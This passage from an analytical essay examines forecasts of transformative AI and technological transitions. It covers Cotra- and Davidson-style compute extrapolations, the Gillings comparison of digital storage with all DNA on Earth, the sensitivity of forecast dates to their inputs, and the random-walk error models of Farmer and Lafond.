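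Changing only that input shortens the combined doubling time from nine months to five. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox made a fuller correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Crox replaced assumed growth in effective compute of about 2.5 times a year with a measured 12 times, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The date moved to about 2030 only when Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate, which brought the threshold closer.

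Astral Codex Ten says the growth rates account for the whole shift to 2030, which doesn't fit Crox's breakdown. It also says Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year. Cotra's three inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, so Crox's figure seems better for that period.

### The same three trends today

Spending has since departed further from Cotra's assumptions than algorithmic progress has. She expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year, a doubling time of under seven months. Multiplying that by the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly. Because training compute already reflects both spending and hardware prices, a forecaster who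 multiplies its growth by hardware progress counts the hardware twice.

For algorithms, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

| Factor | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Latest estimates |
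|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 2 years | 8.4 years | 6.6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2–3 years | 1.6 years | 8.4 months |
| Combined doubling time | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |

The latest rates add up to 3.8 doublings a year, or about 14-fold growth. The algorithmic figure is the least certain of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6 times when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, and it includes improvements made after the main training run.

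These estimates differ partly because they don't measure quite the same thing. The algorithmic doubling time ranges from about 2 to 18 months, but the combined doubling time ranges only from about 1.4 to 3.9 months, because spending and hardware contribute 2.4 doublings a year regardless of algorithmic progress.

The factors may not be independent, which is a harder problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that much of the efficiency gain appears only in large training runs. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but for small models the gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the hardware gain over the same period. At 2023 levels of computation, 72% of the measured improvement, counted in doublings, came from replacing an older type of neural network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language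 models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

The product rule correctly describes past growth, whatever caused it, but it can mislead a forecaster who slows one factor and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose spending stops growing. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute doubles every six months. But if three quarters of algorithmic progress depends on growth in computation, and that share slows in proportion to it, the doubling time becomes about ten months.

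Spending will have to slow at some point. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year three years later. Crox expected the growth in training compute to become unaffordable around 2030 unless AI that could do most human work seemed very close.

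In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, the 24 doublings to the middle anchor would take a little over six years at the latest rates, from 2025 to 2031, but would require a single training run costing more than $2 trillion. If spending stopped rising at $180 billion, the date would be about 2033, or 2036 if algorithms also improved more slowly. These dates are all earlier than the 2045 that her original rates give, and they assume that the transition requires only enough effective compute.

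### The next limiting factor

In *Life Before Earth* (2013), the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon reject dates drawn from a single technology. They argue that economies direct money towards whatever is holding them back. Industries that receive this money, such as computing and biotechnology, improve very quickly for a while, but once they are no longer the main constraint, further improvement makes less difference. A forecaster who extends the curve for computer speed is therefore following a technology chosen because it was important in the past.

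They preferred broad indicators, such as the number of scientific papers, which doubles every 15 years, and the number of patents, which doubles about every 25. From these they estimated that the "functional complexity" of human civilisation doubles about every 20 years, roughly 20 times more slowly than the technologies that attract attention. They saw no sign of machines replacing people and expected the 20-year figure to stay stable.

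The strength of the objection depends on which rule applies. It is weak when the factors multiply. Adding a fourth factor that doubles every 20 years to Cotra's three would raise her combined rate slightly, from 1.3 to 1.35 doublings a year. In her model, a developer can make up for slow chips with more money or better algorithms.

The objection is much stronger if machine intelligence also requires an input that computation can't replace. If that input doubles every 20 years and has to grow eightfold, it will take 60 years, however fast chips improve. But if the world already has enough of it, its slow growth causes no delay. To establish a bottleneck, a critic therefore has to name the input and estimate how far it falls short, as well as show that it grows slowly. Sharov and Gordon neither name such an input for machine intelligence nor estimate a shortfall. They argue that people control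 the resources and wouldn't let machines take over, but that is a political claim and doesn't include a growth rate.

Sharov and Gordon's 20-year figure can't fill the gap because it describes civilisation as a whole, and a fast-growing part can be too small to show up in the total. A part that starts as a millionth of the whole and doubles every two years would take about 44 years to overtake a remainder that doubles every 20. Counts of papers and patents are also weak measures of what a civilisation can do. Sharov and Gordon are less cautious about extrapolation elsewhere in the same paper, where they extend a trend in genome size back to 9.7 billion years ago and conclude that life is older than the Earth.

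Their forecast for computing itself has held up poorly. In 2013 they thought computation had become a cheap commodity and that further progress would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold, and AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it. Computation has become a major constraint again, which fits their general point that the limiting factor changes.

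Cotra accepted part of the objection in advance. She thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI arriving early, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could delay it, and underestimated the chance for later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. The next constraint may be the organisation of research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could make limited progress if their work is hard to divide, coordinate and put back together. He treats this difficulty as a parameter that existing models leave out. Until someone measures it, forecasters can't say whether it would delay the date by months or decades.

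## Why do some authors expect a transition in about a century?

Cotra's thresholds were estimates of the computation needed to train one very capable AI system. Forecasts of a transition in about a century tend instead to compare human technology with all life on Earth. The most explicit comparison is by Gillings and another biologist, with the communication researcher Martin Hilbert. It starts from Hilbert and López's measurements of the world's data storage.

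### The comparison with DNA

Gillings and colleagues compare digital information with earlier ways of storing and copying information. Early organisms stored their genes in RNA, which is copied with roughly one error in every 10,000 to a million letters. DNA reduced that to at most one in 100 million and allowed much longer genomes. Later, language and writing let people pass on information outside their genes. Each new way of storing and copying information made new kinds of organisation possible, such as bodies with many cells or societies with a shared culture. They think digital information could do the same. Computers can copy it with almost no errors, and its share of the world's stored information rose from less than 1% in the mid-1980s to more than 99% three decades later.

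They then compare the amount of digital storage with the information in all the DNA on Earth. Digital storage had doubled about every 2.5 years for three decades and reached about 5 × 10^21 bytes, or 5 zettabytes (ZB), in 2014. All the DNA on Earth contains about 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the paired letters of the genetic code. Each pair can take four forms and so needs two bits. One byte can therefore hold four pairs, and all DNA amounts to about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They calculate that digital storage would match this in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30 to 38% a year.

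The gap is

log2(1.325 × 10^37 / 5 × 10^21) = log2(2.65 × 10^15) ≈ 51.2 doublings

and the waiting time depends on the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Wait from 2014 | Year of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2 years | 102 years | 2116 |
| 38% | 2.2 years | 110 years | 2124 |
| 32% | 2.5 years | 128 years | 2142 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 135 years | 2149 |
| 7% | 10 years | 512 years | 2526 |

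The published figure of 110 years is therefore based on the top of the range. Elsewhere in the paper, Gillings and colleagues write that the crossing will come "within a century". That would require growth of 43% a year, more than any rate they give. Macquarie University, where Gillings works, announced the result as "about a hundred years".

Even 30% a year may be too high for the long run. Digital storage grew faster than total storage because it was also replacing paper, film and tape. Now that nearly everything is digital, digital storage can grow only about as fast as the total. Hilbert and López found that total storage grew by 23 to 25% a year, and at that rate the transition would be roughly 160 to 170 years away.

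### Where the DNA figure comes from

The threshold comes from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015). For each major group of organisms, they multiplied an estimated number of cells by an average genome size. Bacteria and other prokaryotes have about 5 × 10^30 cells with 3.2 million base pairs each, which makes 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs. For plants, they estimated the number of cells by dividing the average of four biomass estimates by an assumed mass per cell. Multiplying that by about 6 billion base pairs per cell gave 3.6 × 10^37, or two thirds of the total. Animals, including people, have less than 1% of the world's DNA.

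The uncertainty is large (±3.6 × 10^37 base pairs), and most of it comes from plants. Landenmark and colleagues checked the total against estimates from typical DNA concentrations in soil and in water, which each gave a little over 10^37 base pairs, and from the amount of organic carbon on Earth, which gave 5.9 × 10^37. They consider their total a lower bound, partly because they assumed one copy of the genome per cell for every group except animals, while many plants and bacteria carry several.

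This affects the date less than it seems to. The top of their range is about five times the bottom, and a fivefold increase is a little over two doublings, which takes about five years at 38% growth.

### Storage since 2014

The growth rate matters much more, and storage has fallen well behind the trend. The world had roughly 13 ZB of installed storage capacity in 2026, according to Western Digital's *The Next AI Challenge*, which uses figures from the market research firm IDC. If capacity had grown 30 to 38% a year from 5 ZB in 2014, it would have reached between 116 and 239 ZB by then.

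Different definitions may explain some of this shortfall. IDC counts six types of storage media and includes all the capacity deployed over the years, except on devices that have failed or gone out of use. In 2019, it expected capacity to more than double in five years to 11.7 ZB, according to I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019). Capacity in 2018 must therefore have been below 6 ZB, so 5 ZB was probably too high for 2014 by IDC's measure.

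Comparing IDC's figures with each other is safer. Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reports IDC's estimate for 2020 as 6.7 ZB, and IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2022–2026* gives 7.9 ZB for 2021. If capacity grows from 6.7 to 13 ZB in six years, it grows about 12% a year and doubles in just over six years. IDC had expected 19% a year from 2020 to 2025. At the actual pace, matching all DNA would take about another 310 years. If capacity doubles again by 2030, as IDC now expects, the doubling time will be four years, and matching all DNA at that pace would take about 200 years.

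Data production is still growing quickly, and IDC expects it to rise 27% a year, from 274 ZB in 2026 to 718 ZB in 2030. But less than 2% of the data created or copied in 2020 survived into 2021, according to IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*. Official figures reported by 张 (2026) in *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB* show that China produced 52.26 ZB in 2025, up 27.3%, while its total stored data reached only 2.53 ZB, up 21.1%. The DNA in living cells is a stock, so it should be compared with stored data rather than data produced.

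AI could speed up or slow down storage growth. In a survey that Western Digital commissioned from IDC, about three quarters of organisations said AI had led them to keep data longer, though Western Digital sells disk drives and has an interest in that answer. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), analysts at IDC, found that rising component prices had left customers paying more for less capacity. A few years of slow growth don't rule out an average of 38% over a century, but growth would now have to exceed 38% to reach that average.

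### Other estimates of about a century

The closest parallel is Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, who compared how much information living things and machines send. On the biological side, they counted only prokaryotes, and only those in biofilms, the dense layers in which a large share of them live. They multiplied four numbers:

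7 × 10^29 cells × 6 neighbours × 0.004 × 10^−4 bits per second ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second

The third number is the fraction of cells communicating at any moment. They assumed that 40% of cells are active and that active cells signal 1% of the time.

Internet traffic was about 3.8 × 10^14 bits per second in 2017 and was forecast to grow by 26% a year. At that rate, it would double every three years and reach the threshold after 32 doublings, in about 2113. Lingam and colleagues warn that growth may not continue for that long and that two of the biological inputs are poorly known. For example, experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* have found signalling rates as high as 10^−2 bits per second. Using that figure would raise the threshold a hundredfold and delay the crossing by about 20 years.

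They find it intriguing that their date is so close to the one for DNA, but the match is weak support. One forecast has 51 doublings of a little over two years each, and the other has 32 doublings of three years each. The forecasts differ in both the number of doublings and the time each takes, and the two differences happen to cancel.

A century also appears in the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, asks how long a civilisation's technology stays detectable from Earth. Very early technology is too weak to detect, and very advanced technology may work in ways we don't know how to look for. If the level of technology grows exponentially, the dating formula gives the length of the detectable period, with the lowest detectable level as the starting point and the highest as the threshold. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a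 millionfold, or 20 doublings, before it becomes obsolete. A doubling time of five years then gives a detectable period of about 100 years, 25 years gives 500, and 100 years gives 2,000. If advanced AI cut the doubling time to a year or less, the period would shrink to about two decades.

Garrett chose both inputs as plausible round numbers. The longer doubling times come from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grew before 1900 and around 1950, and the five-year figure is a compromise between fast fields such as computing and slower ones. Garrett describes the result as only weakly sensitive to the millionfold assumption, but a factor of 10^15 would lengthen the period from 100 years to 250. The best evidence for a short period is that radio transmission on Earth went from a few powerful antennas broadcasting in all directions to billions of weak, highly directional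 devices in less than 50 years, and these devices are much harder to detect from far away.

In *The Information Catastrophe*, the physicist Melvin Vopson (2020) sets a far higher threshold, the point at which the total number of bits people have produced equals the number of atoms in the Earth, about 10^50. Starting from 7.3 × 10^21 bits a year, he calculates that this would take about 150 years at 50% annual growth, 340 years at 20% and 1,200 years at 5%. He also calculates that at 20% growth, within about 250 years, just writing the data would take as much power as the whole world now uses, even with the most efficient storage that physics allows. His claim that data will eventually make up half the Earth's mass depends on a proposed equivalence between information and mass that no experiment has confirmed.

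The running total greatly overstates what anyone would need to store, because it includes every bit ever produced and people delete nearly all of them. The atom count is more useful as a check on other forecasts. If digital storage grew by 38% a year until it matched all DNA, growth at the same rate would bring it to one bit for every atom in the Earth only 86 years later. Such growth has to end, and the 110-year forecast requires it to last until after storage passes DNA. Even matching all DNA with disks like those of 2020, which held about a trillion bits per square inch, would take a recording surface more than 100 million times the area of the Earth.

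| Forecast | What grows | Threshold | Gap in doublings | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillings and colleagues | Stored digital data | All DNA on Earth | 51 | 2.2 years | 110 years |
| Lingam and colleagues | Internet traffic | Signalling between prokaryotes | 32 | 3 years | 96 years |
| Garrett | Level of technology | A million times the first detectable level | 20 | 5 years | 100 years |
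| Vopson, 50% growth | All bits produced | Atoms in the Earth | over 90 | 1.7 years | 150 years |
| Vopson, 20% growth | All bits produced | Atoms in the Earth | over 90 | 3.8 years | 340 years |

### Does equal quantity mean a transition?

Even if digital storage matches the world's DNA in 2124, that alone would not imply a transition. The reasons Gillings and colleagues give for expecting one concern how digital information behaves rather than how much of it there is.

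Digital information replicates, and more accurately than genes do. It can also be turned back into genes. Biologists already store the genomes of many species as computer files, and they have built a working bacterial genome from such a file.

Digital information is also subject to a kind of selection. A video multiplies when people share it, while most posts are never copied. Gillings and colleagues admit that this differs from natural selection, because much of the variation is deliberate. People edit a Wikipedia article to improve it, whereas mutations in DNA are random. In most of their examples, people also decide what gets copied. Their best counterexample is the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which is mostly automatic.

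They also argue that the two systems are merging. Deaf children hear through cochlear implants, algorithms carry out most stock trades, and about a third of American marriages begin online. Gillings and colleagues think people and digital systems could divide the work of handling information and so form a larger unit, as happened in earlier biological transitions. But Gillings warned in the Macquarie University announcement that any symbiosis can become parasitic, with one partner doing much better than the other.

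All of this could be true whether the world stores 5 ZB or a million billion times as much. A cochlear implant, for example, works the same way in either case. Gillings and colleagues conclude that a major transition is already under way. The date they give is when one quantity passes another, and they don't show that the transition begins or ends then.

The amount of data does matter for one of their arguments. New genes often arise when existing pieces of DNA recombine, and algorithms can likewise find new combinations in existing data. More data allows more combinations, which is a reason to expect larger effects as storage grows. But the benefit should increase gradually, and this argument gives no particular reason to expect a transition when the number of bytes equals the number of base pairs.

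The history of life also suggests that quantity is a poor guide to major transitions. Animals developed nervous systems, and one species developed language, yet all animals together have less than 1% of the world's DNA. Plants now have about twice as much DNA as prokaryotes, so they must have overtaken prokaryotes at some point, but biologists don't list that as a transition. They do list the origin of the eukaryotic cell, the complex type found in plants and animals, though the first such cells held a negligible share of the world's DNA.

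Computers overtook the brain without bringing a transition, and technology has passed other biological benchmarks without one too. In 2014, digital technology stored about 500 times as much information as the genomes of all living people, counting one genome per person. If storage doubled every 2.5 years, it passed that level in the early 1990s. Lingam and colleagues cite an estimate that the mass of human-made objects overtook the mass of all living things in about 2020. This comparison of masses covers the whole biosphere, so it still applies even if, as a defender could argue, the biosphere is a more important benchmark than human genomes.

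Digital storage could overtake DNA in a century or could have done so already, depending on whether copies count as separate information. Landenmark and colleagues count every base pair in every cell, so they count the genome of a tree with a trillion identical cells a trillion times. They argue that even clones interact with their surroundings differently, and that a species needs many individuals to survive. This is a reasonable way to measure how much DNA is active in the biosphere, but a less reasonable way to measure how much there is to know from it. Digital storage totals also include copies, so the comparison is at least consistent. But even if the Earth had a trillion species, each with a genome as long as the average plant's, one copy of each genome would take about 1.5 × 10^21 bytes, less than a third of what digital devices stored in 2014. Counting one genome per species ignores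 differences between individuals, and removing duplicates from the digital total would lower it as well.

Bits and base pairs are also used differently. A living cell reads its DNA to make the proteins it needs, while most stored files go unread. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that if cells were reading all the world's DNA at once, they would process about 10^39 letters per second. Lingam and colleagues quote a forecast that all the world's computers will reach about 10^23 operations per second in 2030. The biological figure is a maximum, since even actively growing *E. coli* read only about a quarter of their genes at a time, and reading a letter of DNA is not the same as a calculation. But the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the statement by Gillings and colleagues that computers have matched the rate at which living things process information, which they based on a comparison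 with human brains. Lingam and colleagues suggest that future work should distinguish raw quantities of information from semantic information, roughly the part that carries meaning for the system using it. Nobody has yet estimated the amount of semantic information in the whole biosphere or in all digital data.

A more relevant question may be whether digital systems can keep themselves going. Gillings and colleagues accept that these systems need outside energy and instructions to reproduce, but reply that an animal without food can't reproduce either. The analogy is weak because animals find their own food, while digital systems depend on people to build data centres, power them and replace broken disks. A forecaster trying to date the change that Gillings and colleagues describe would do better to track how much of that work machines can do without people.

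## How far does the date move when the inputs change?

Nobody knows the present level, the threshold or the doubling time exactly, whatever quantity a forecaster tracks. If we assume for now that growth stays exponential, the dating formula shows how far an error in each input moves the date.

### Errors that multiply and errors that add

An error in the doubling time d stretches or shrinks the whole wait T in proportion. If d is 20% longer than the forecaster thinks, so is T. An error in the threshold adds a fixed number of years instead. If the true threshold is k times as high as the forecaster assumed, the quantity needs log2(k) more doublings, and the wait grows by

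ΔT = d × log2(k)

however long it was to begin with. Overestimating the present level by a factor of k has the same effect. A thousandfold error in either is worth about ten doublings, which means 20 years for a technology that doubles every two years and 100 years for one that doubles every ten.

| Gap in doublings | Threshold divided by present level | Wait at 2 years per doubling | At 3 years | At 5 years | At 10 years |
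|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| 25 | 34 million | 50 years | 75 years | 125 years | 250 years |
| 50 | 10^15 | 100 years | 150 years | 250 years | 500 years |

Forecasts across a long gap depend mostly on the growth rate, because an error in the doubling time is repeated with every doubling. With 50 doublings to go, a 20% error in the doubling time moves the date by the equivalent of ten doublings, as much as a thousandfold error in the threshold would. With 10 doublings to go, the same 20% error moves the date only as much as a fourfold error in the threshold would.

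A set of forecasts for whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a brain in software, shows both effects. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail, using separate trends for supercomputers and commodity computers. AI Impacts (2015) lists the results for three levels.

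| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of firing neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within cells | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry within cells | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The highest threshold is ten million times the lowest, a difference of about 23 doublings. The dates imply that computing power doubles every 1.1 years on the supercomputer trend and every 1.9 years on the commodity trend, so 23 doublings take 25 years on the first trend and 45 on the second. Switching trends moves the date by 23 years at the lowest threshold and by 43 at the highest.

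A small change in the growth rate moves the date much more when growth is slow, which can be easy to miss when rates are given in percent. In Vopson's calculation of when people will have produced as many bits as there are atoms in the Earth, cutting annual growth from 50% to 20% adds about 190 years. Cutting it from 5% to 1% adds almost 5,000 years, bringing the total wait to about 6,000.

Vopson included the 1% figure as a conservative case, because people constantly erase old data. But erasing a constant share reduces the amount of data without slowing its growth. At 20% growth, keeping only one bit in 50 would delay the crossing by about 21 years.

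### The DNA forecast

The gap between digital storage and the world's DNA is 51 doublings, so the crossing date is very sensitive to the growth rate and rather insensitive to the biological estimates. The published uncertainty in the amount of DNA shifts the date by about five years. Plants in the database that Landenmark and colleagues used average 2.9 genome copies per cell, and most surveyed bacteria have fewer than ten. Assuming 2.9 copies in every plant cell and ten in every prokaryote, instead of one each, would make the total about five times as large and, at 38% annual growth, delay the crossing by another five years.

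Changing the growth rate moves the date far more. IDC (2020) estimated that the world's installed storage capacity would reach 6.8 ZB in 2020 and forecast growth of 17.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. Extending that rate puts the crossing in about 2235, more than a century later than the 2124 date obtained with 38% annual growth.

IDC also forecast that the amount of data stored would grow by 20.4% a year, as people filled more of the available space, of which they were using only about 60% in 2019. Starting from stored data instead of capacity lowers the present level, which adds about three years. But the faster growth more than offsets this, and the crossing comes earlier, in about 2212.

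That rate may be a sensible forecast for five years, but it can't last for two hundred. If both of IDC's growth rates continued, the world's stored data would exceed its storage capacity by about 2042.

Even IDC's capacity forecast was too high, because the world did not reach the level it implied for 2024 until around 2026. IDC (2025) describes capacity expansion as "defined by uncertainty and restraint".

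### Progress as a random walk

Trying out different growth rates shows how far a date can move, but it doesn't show how likely each date is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate this by treating progress as a random walk with drift. They use the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost, y, and assume that

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average change per year, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K.

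To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past m years and assume it will continue. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Future shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, typically by K/√m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

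variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and a misjudged trend contribute equally to the error when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data reach back. For much shorter forecasts, shocks cause most of the error, which grows with the square root of the horizon. For much longer ones, the misjudged trend causes most of it, and the error grows in proportion to the horizon. With 30 years of data, the typical error in a 100-year forecast is almost six times that in a 10-year forecast. Knowing the true trend would only halve the 100-year error.

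Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

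The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that partly carry over, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter θ for the share of each shock that returns the next year, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon. In long forecasts, this carryover nearly doubles the variance and so makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large.

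They chose a θ of 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. Averaging direct estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The records are too short to measure θ reliably, so the higher value may be compensating for something else, such as occasional changes in the trend. For a forecaster who mainly needs realistic error margins, this uncertainty matters less than how well the value matches the forecast errors.

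Forecast errors also shrank as the record lengthened from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected from the model with a constant drift. This suggests that a forecaster should use all the available data. But a constant drift is harder to reconcile with Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing fell at very different rates in different periods. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge such evidence and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

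The hindcasts probably make progress look somewhat more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies whose full records showed improvement, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. They excluded nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost rose. About three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and only four are hardware. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at horizons beyond 11 years tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

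The bigger limitation for century-long forecasts is the length of the records. Farmer and Lafond extended the test to 73 years and found little change in the results, but every hindcast of more than 34 years comes from a single record, the cost of milk in the United States. The error formula therefore has almost no support for 100-year forecasts, although it has good support for 20-year forecasts.

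Another forecasting method would probably produce similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this approach with Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units produced. When one method predicted too low a cost for a technology, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

### From an error in level to a range of dates

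The model gives the likely error in a technology's level at a chosen date, but forecasting a transition requires the range of dates when the technology could reach a chosen level. For each doubling by which the level could be wrong, the date could be wrong by about one doubling time.

A more exact method is to calculate, for each future year, the probability that the technology will be past the threshold:

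P(τ) = Φ((|μ|τ − G) / s(τ))

Here G is the natural logarithm of the gap, s(τ) is the standard deviation of the forecast error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The year in which P reaches 50% is the date from the ordinary dating formula. The years in which it reaches 5% and 95% are the ends of a 90% interval. (Strictly, P is the chance of being past the threshold in that year. A random walk can cross earlier and fall back, but this makes little difference when the drift is strong.)

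Take transistors, whose cost record in Farmer and Lafond's data covers 38 years and therefore 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, so the cost halves every 1.4 years, and K is 0.24. Suppose a transition requires transistors a billion times cheaper than at the end of the record. The gap G is ln(10^9), or 20.7, which is about 30 halvings. The central estimate of the wait is 20.7/0.50, or 41 years. At that horizon,

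τ + τ²/m = 41.4 + 41.4²/37 = 87.7

Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 5.1, and allowing for shocks that carry over raises it to 9.4. The standard deviation is then 3.1, or 4.4 halvings. The predicted cost could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of 20, but 4.4 halvings take only about six years.

The years in which P equals 5% and 95% give a 90% interval of 33 to 54 years. The interval extends further on the late side because errors have more time to build up.

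The date when solar panels will reach a given cost is harder to forecast, even over a shorter period. Their cost halved about every seven years, with a K of 0.15, so the random shocks are larger relative to the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's 17-year forecast from 2013 to 2030, one standard deviation is about 1.5 halvings, or ten years of progress. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

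Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks (K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76|μ|). A fast technology therefore gives a narrower range of dates mainly because each doubling takes less time. Its uncertainty as a percentage of the wait is only somewhat smaller than a slow technology's.

At 38% annual growth, this relationship gives a K of about 0.27. With Hilbert and López's 21 years of storage data, the DNA forecast's central wait of 110 years then has a rough 90% interval of 75 to 190 years.

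This is only an illustration. Farmer and Lafond modelled costs, and they suspect that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. Shocks to the total storage on many kinds of device may also be smaller than shocks to the cost of one technology, which would narrow the range. Storage has grown much more slowly than 38% a year since 2014, so the late end of the range looks more plausible than the early end.

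Recent forecasts from the same research group also have wide ranges. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of technologies with S-curves. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), with a 90% interval of 18 to 290. The top of that interval is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If solar output were doubling every three years, growing from the bottom to the top would take 12 years.

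### Choosing the threshold

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about the threshold. More years of data give a better estimate of the growth rate, but they can't show which level will bring about a transition.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain that range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The highest is 53 doublings above the lowest, or 106 years for a technology that doubles every two years. Some of the disagreement is about how much neurons compute, which experiments could help settle. The rest is about what counts as matching the brain, since copying the chemistry of every cell takes far more computation than performing the same tasks as a person. Measuring the brain can't settle which of these a forecast should be about.

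The DNA comparison has the same problem, since its date depends on whether copies of the same DNA count separately.

The table shows how the date changes with the threshold if the storage trend is held fixed, starting from 5 ZB in 2014 and doubling every 2.5 years. The row for brains uses Gillings and colleagues' figure of about 10^12 bytes per person.

| Threshold | Bytes | Year of crossing |
|---|---|---|
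| One genome for each living person | 10^19 | 1992 |
| One plant-sized genome for each of a trillion species | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2010 |
| Storage capacity of all living people's brains | 7 × 10^21 | 2015 |
| One yottabyte | 10^24 | 2033 |
| All DNA in all cells | 1.3 × 10^37 | 2142 |
| One bit for each atom in the Earth | 10^49 | 2241 |

With this many thresholds available, a forecaster who already knows the trend can find one for almost any date. The choice need not be deliberate, since a threshold that readers or their grandchildren might live to see makes a more interesting forecast than one passed decades ago or one a thousand years away. Published forecasts could therefore cluster in the next century or so even if nothing special happens then.

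Gillings and colleagues took their number from Landenmark and colleagues' separate estimate, so they did not adjust it to get a convenient date. But they did choose which biological total to compare with digital storage, and they discuss several others in the same paper.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by choosing the threshold, and explaining why it should matter, before calculating any dates. The forecaster can also publish a date for every defensible threshold, as Sandberg and Bostrom did for their levels of detail. Cotra went further and weighted her biological anchors to combine them into a single probability distribution. But those weights were her own judgement, and no record of past growth can show whether they were right.

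## What if growth speeds up or levels off?

The calculations so far assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. If that assumption is wrong, a forecast can give the wrong date even with a sensible threshold, because a slight trend in the doubling time adds up over 50 doublings. The table shows the comparison between digital storage and all DNA with each doubling slightly shorter or longer than the last. It starts from 5 ZB in 2014, with a gap of 51 doublings and an initial doubling time of 2.5 years.

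| Each doubling compared with the one before | Wait from 2014 | Year of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 25 years | 2039 |
| 5% shorter | 46 years | 2060 |
| 1% shorter | 101 years | 2115 |
| The same | 128 years | 2142 |
| 1% longer | 166 years | 2180 |
| 5% longer | 558 years | 2572 |

If the doubling time changed by 1% with each doubling, the change would be very hard to see in the data. After 30 years, the doubling time would have changed by only about 12%, well within the uncertainty of many measured values. But it would move the crossing 27 years earlier or 38 years later.

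If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 25 years. The quantity then reaches any threshold, however high, by 2039.

### Hyperbolic growth

The simplest curve of this kind is the hyperbola

N = C / (t* − t)

where C is a constant and t* is the date of the singularity. N doubles when the denominator halves, so each doubling takes half the time that remains. With 100 years to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and the one after that 12.5. This is Ord's growth equation with r equal to 2, which means that doubling the quantity also doubles its percentage growth rate.

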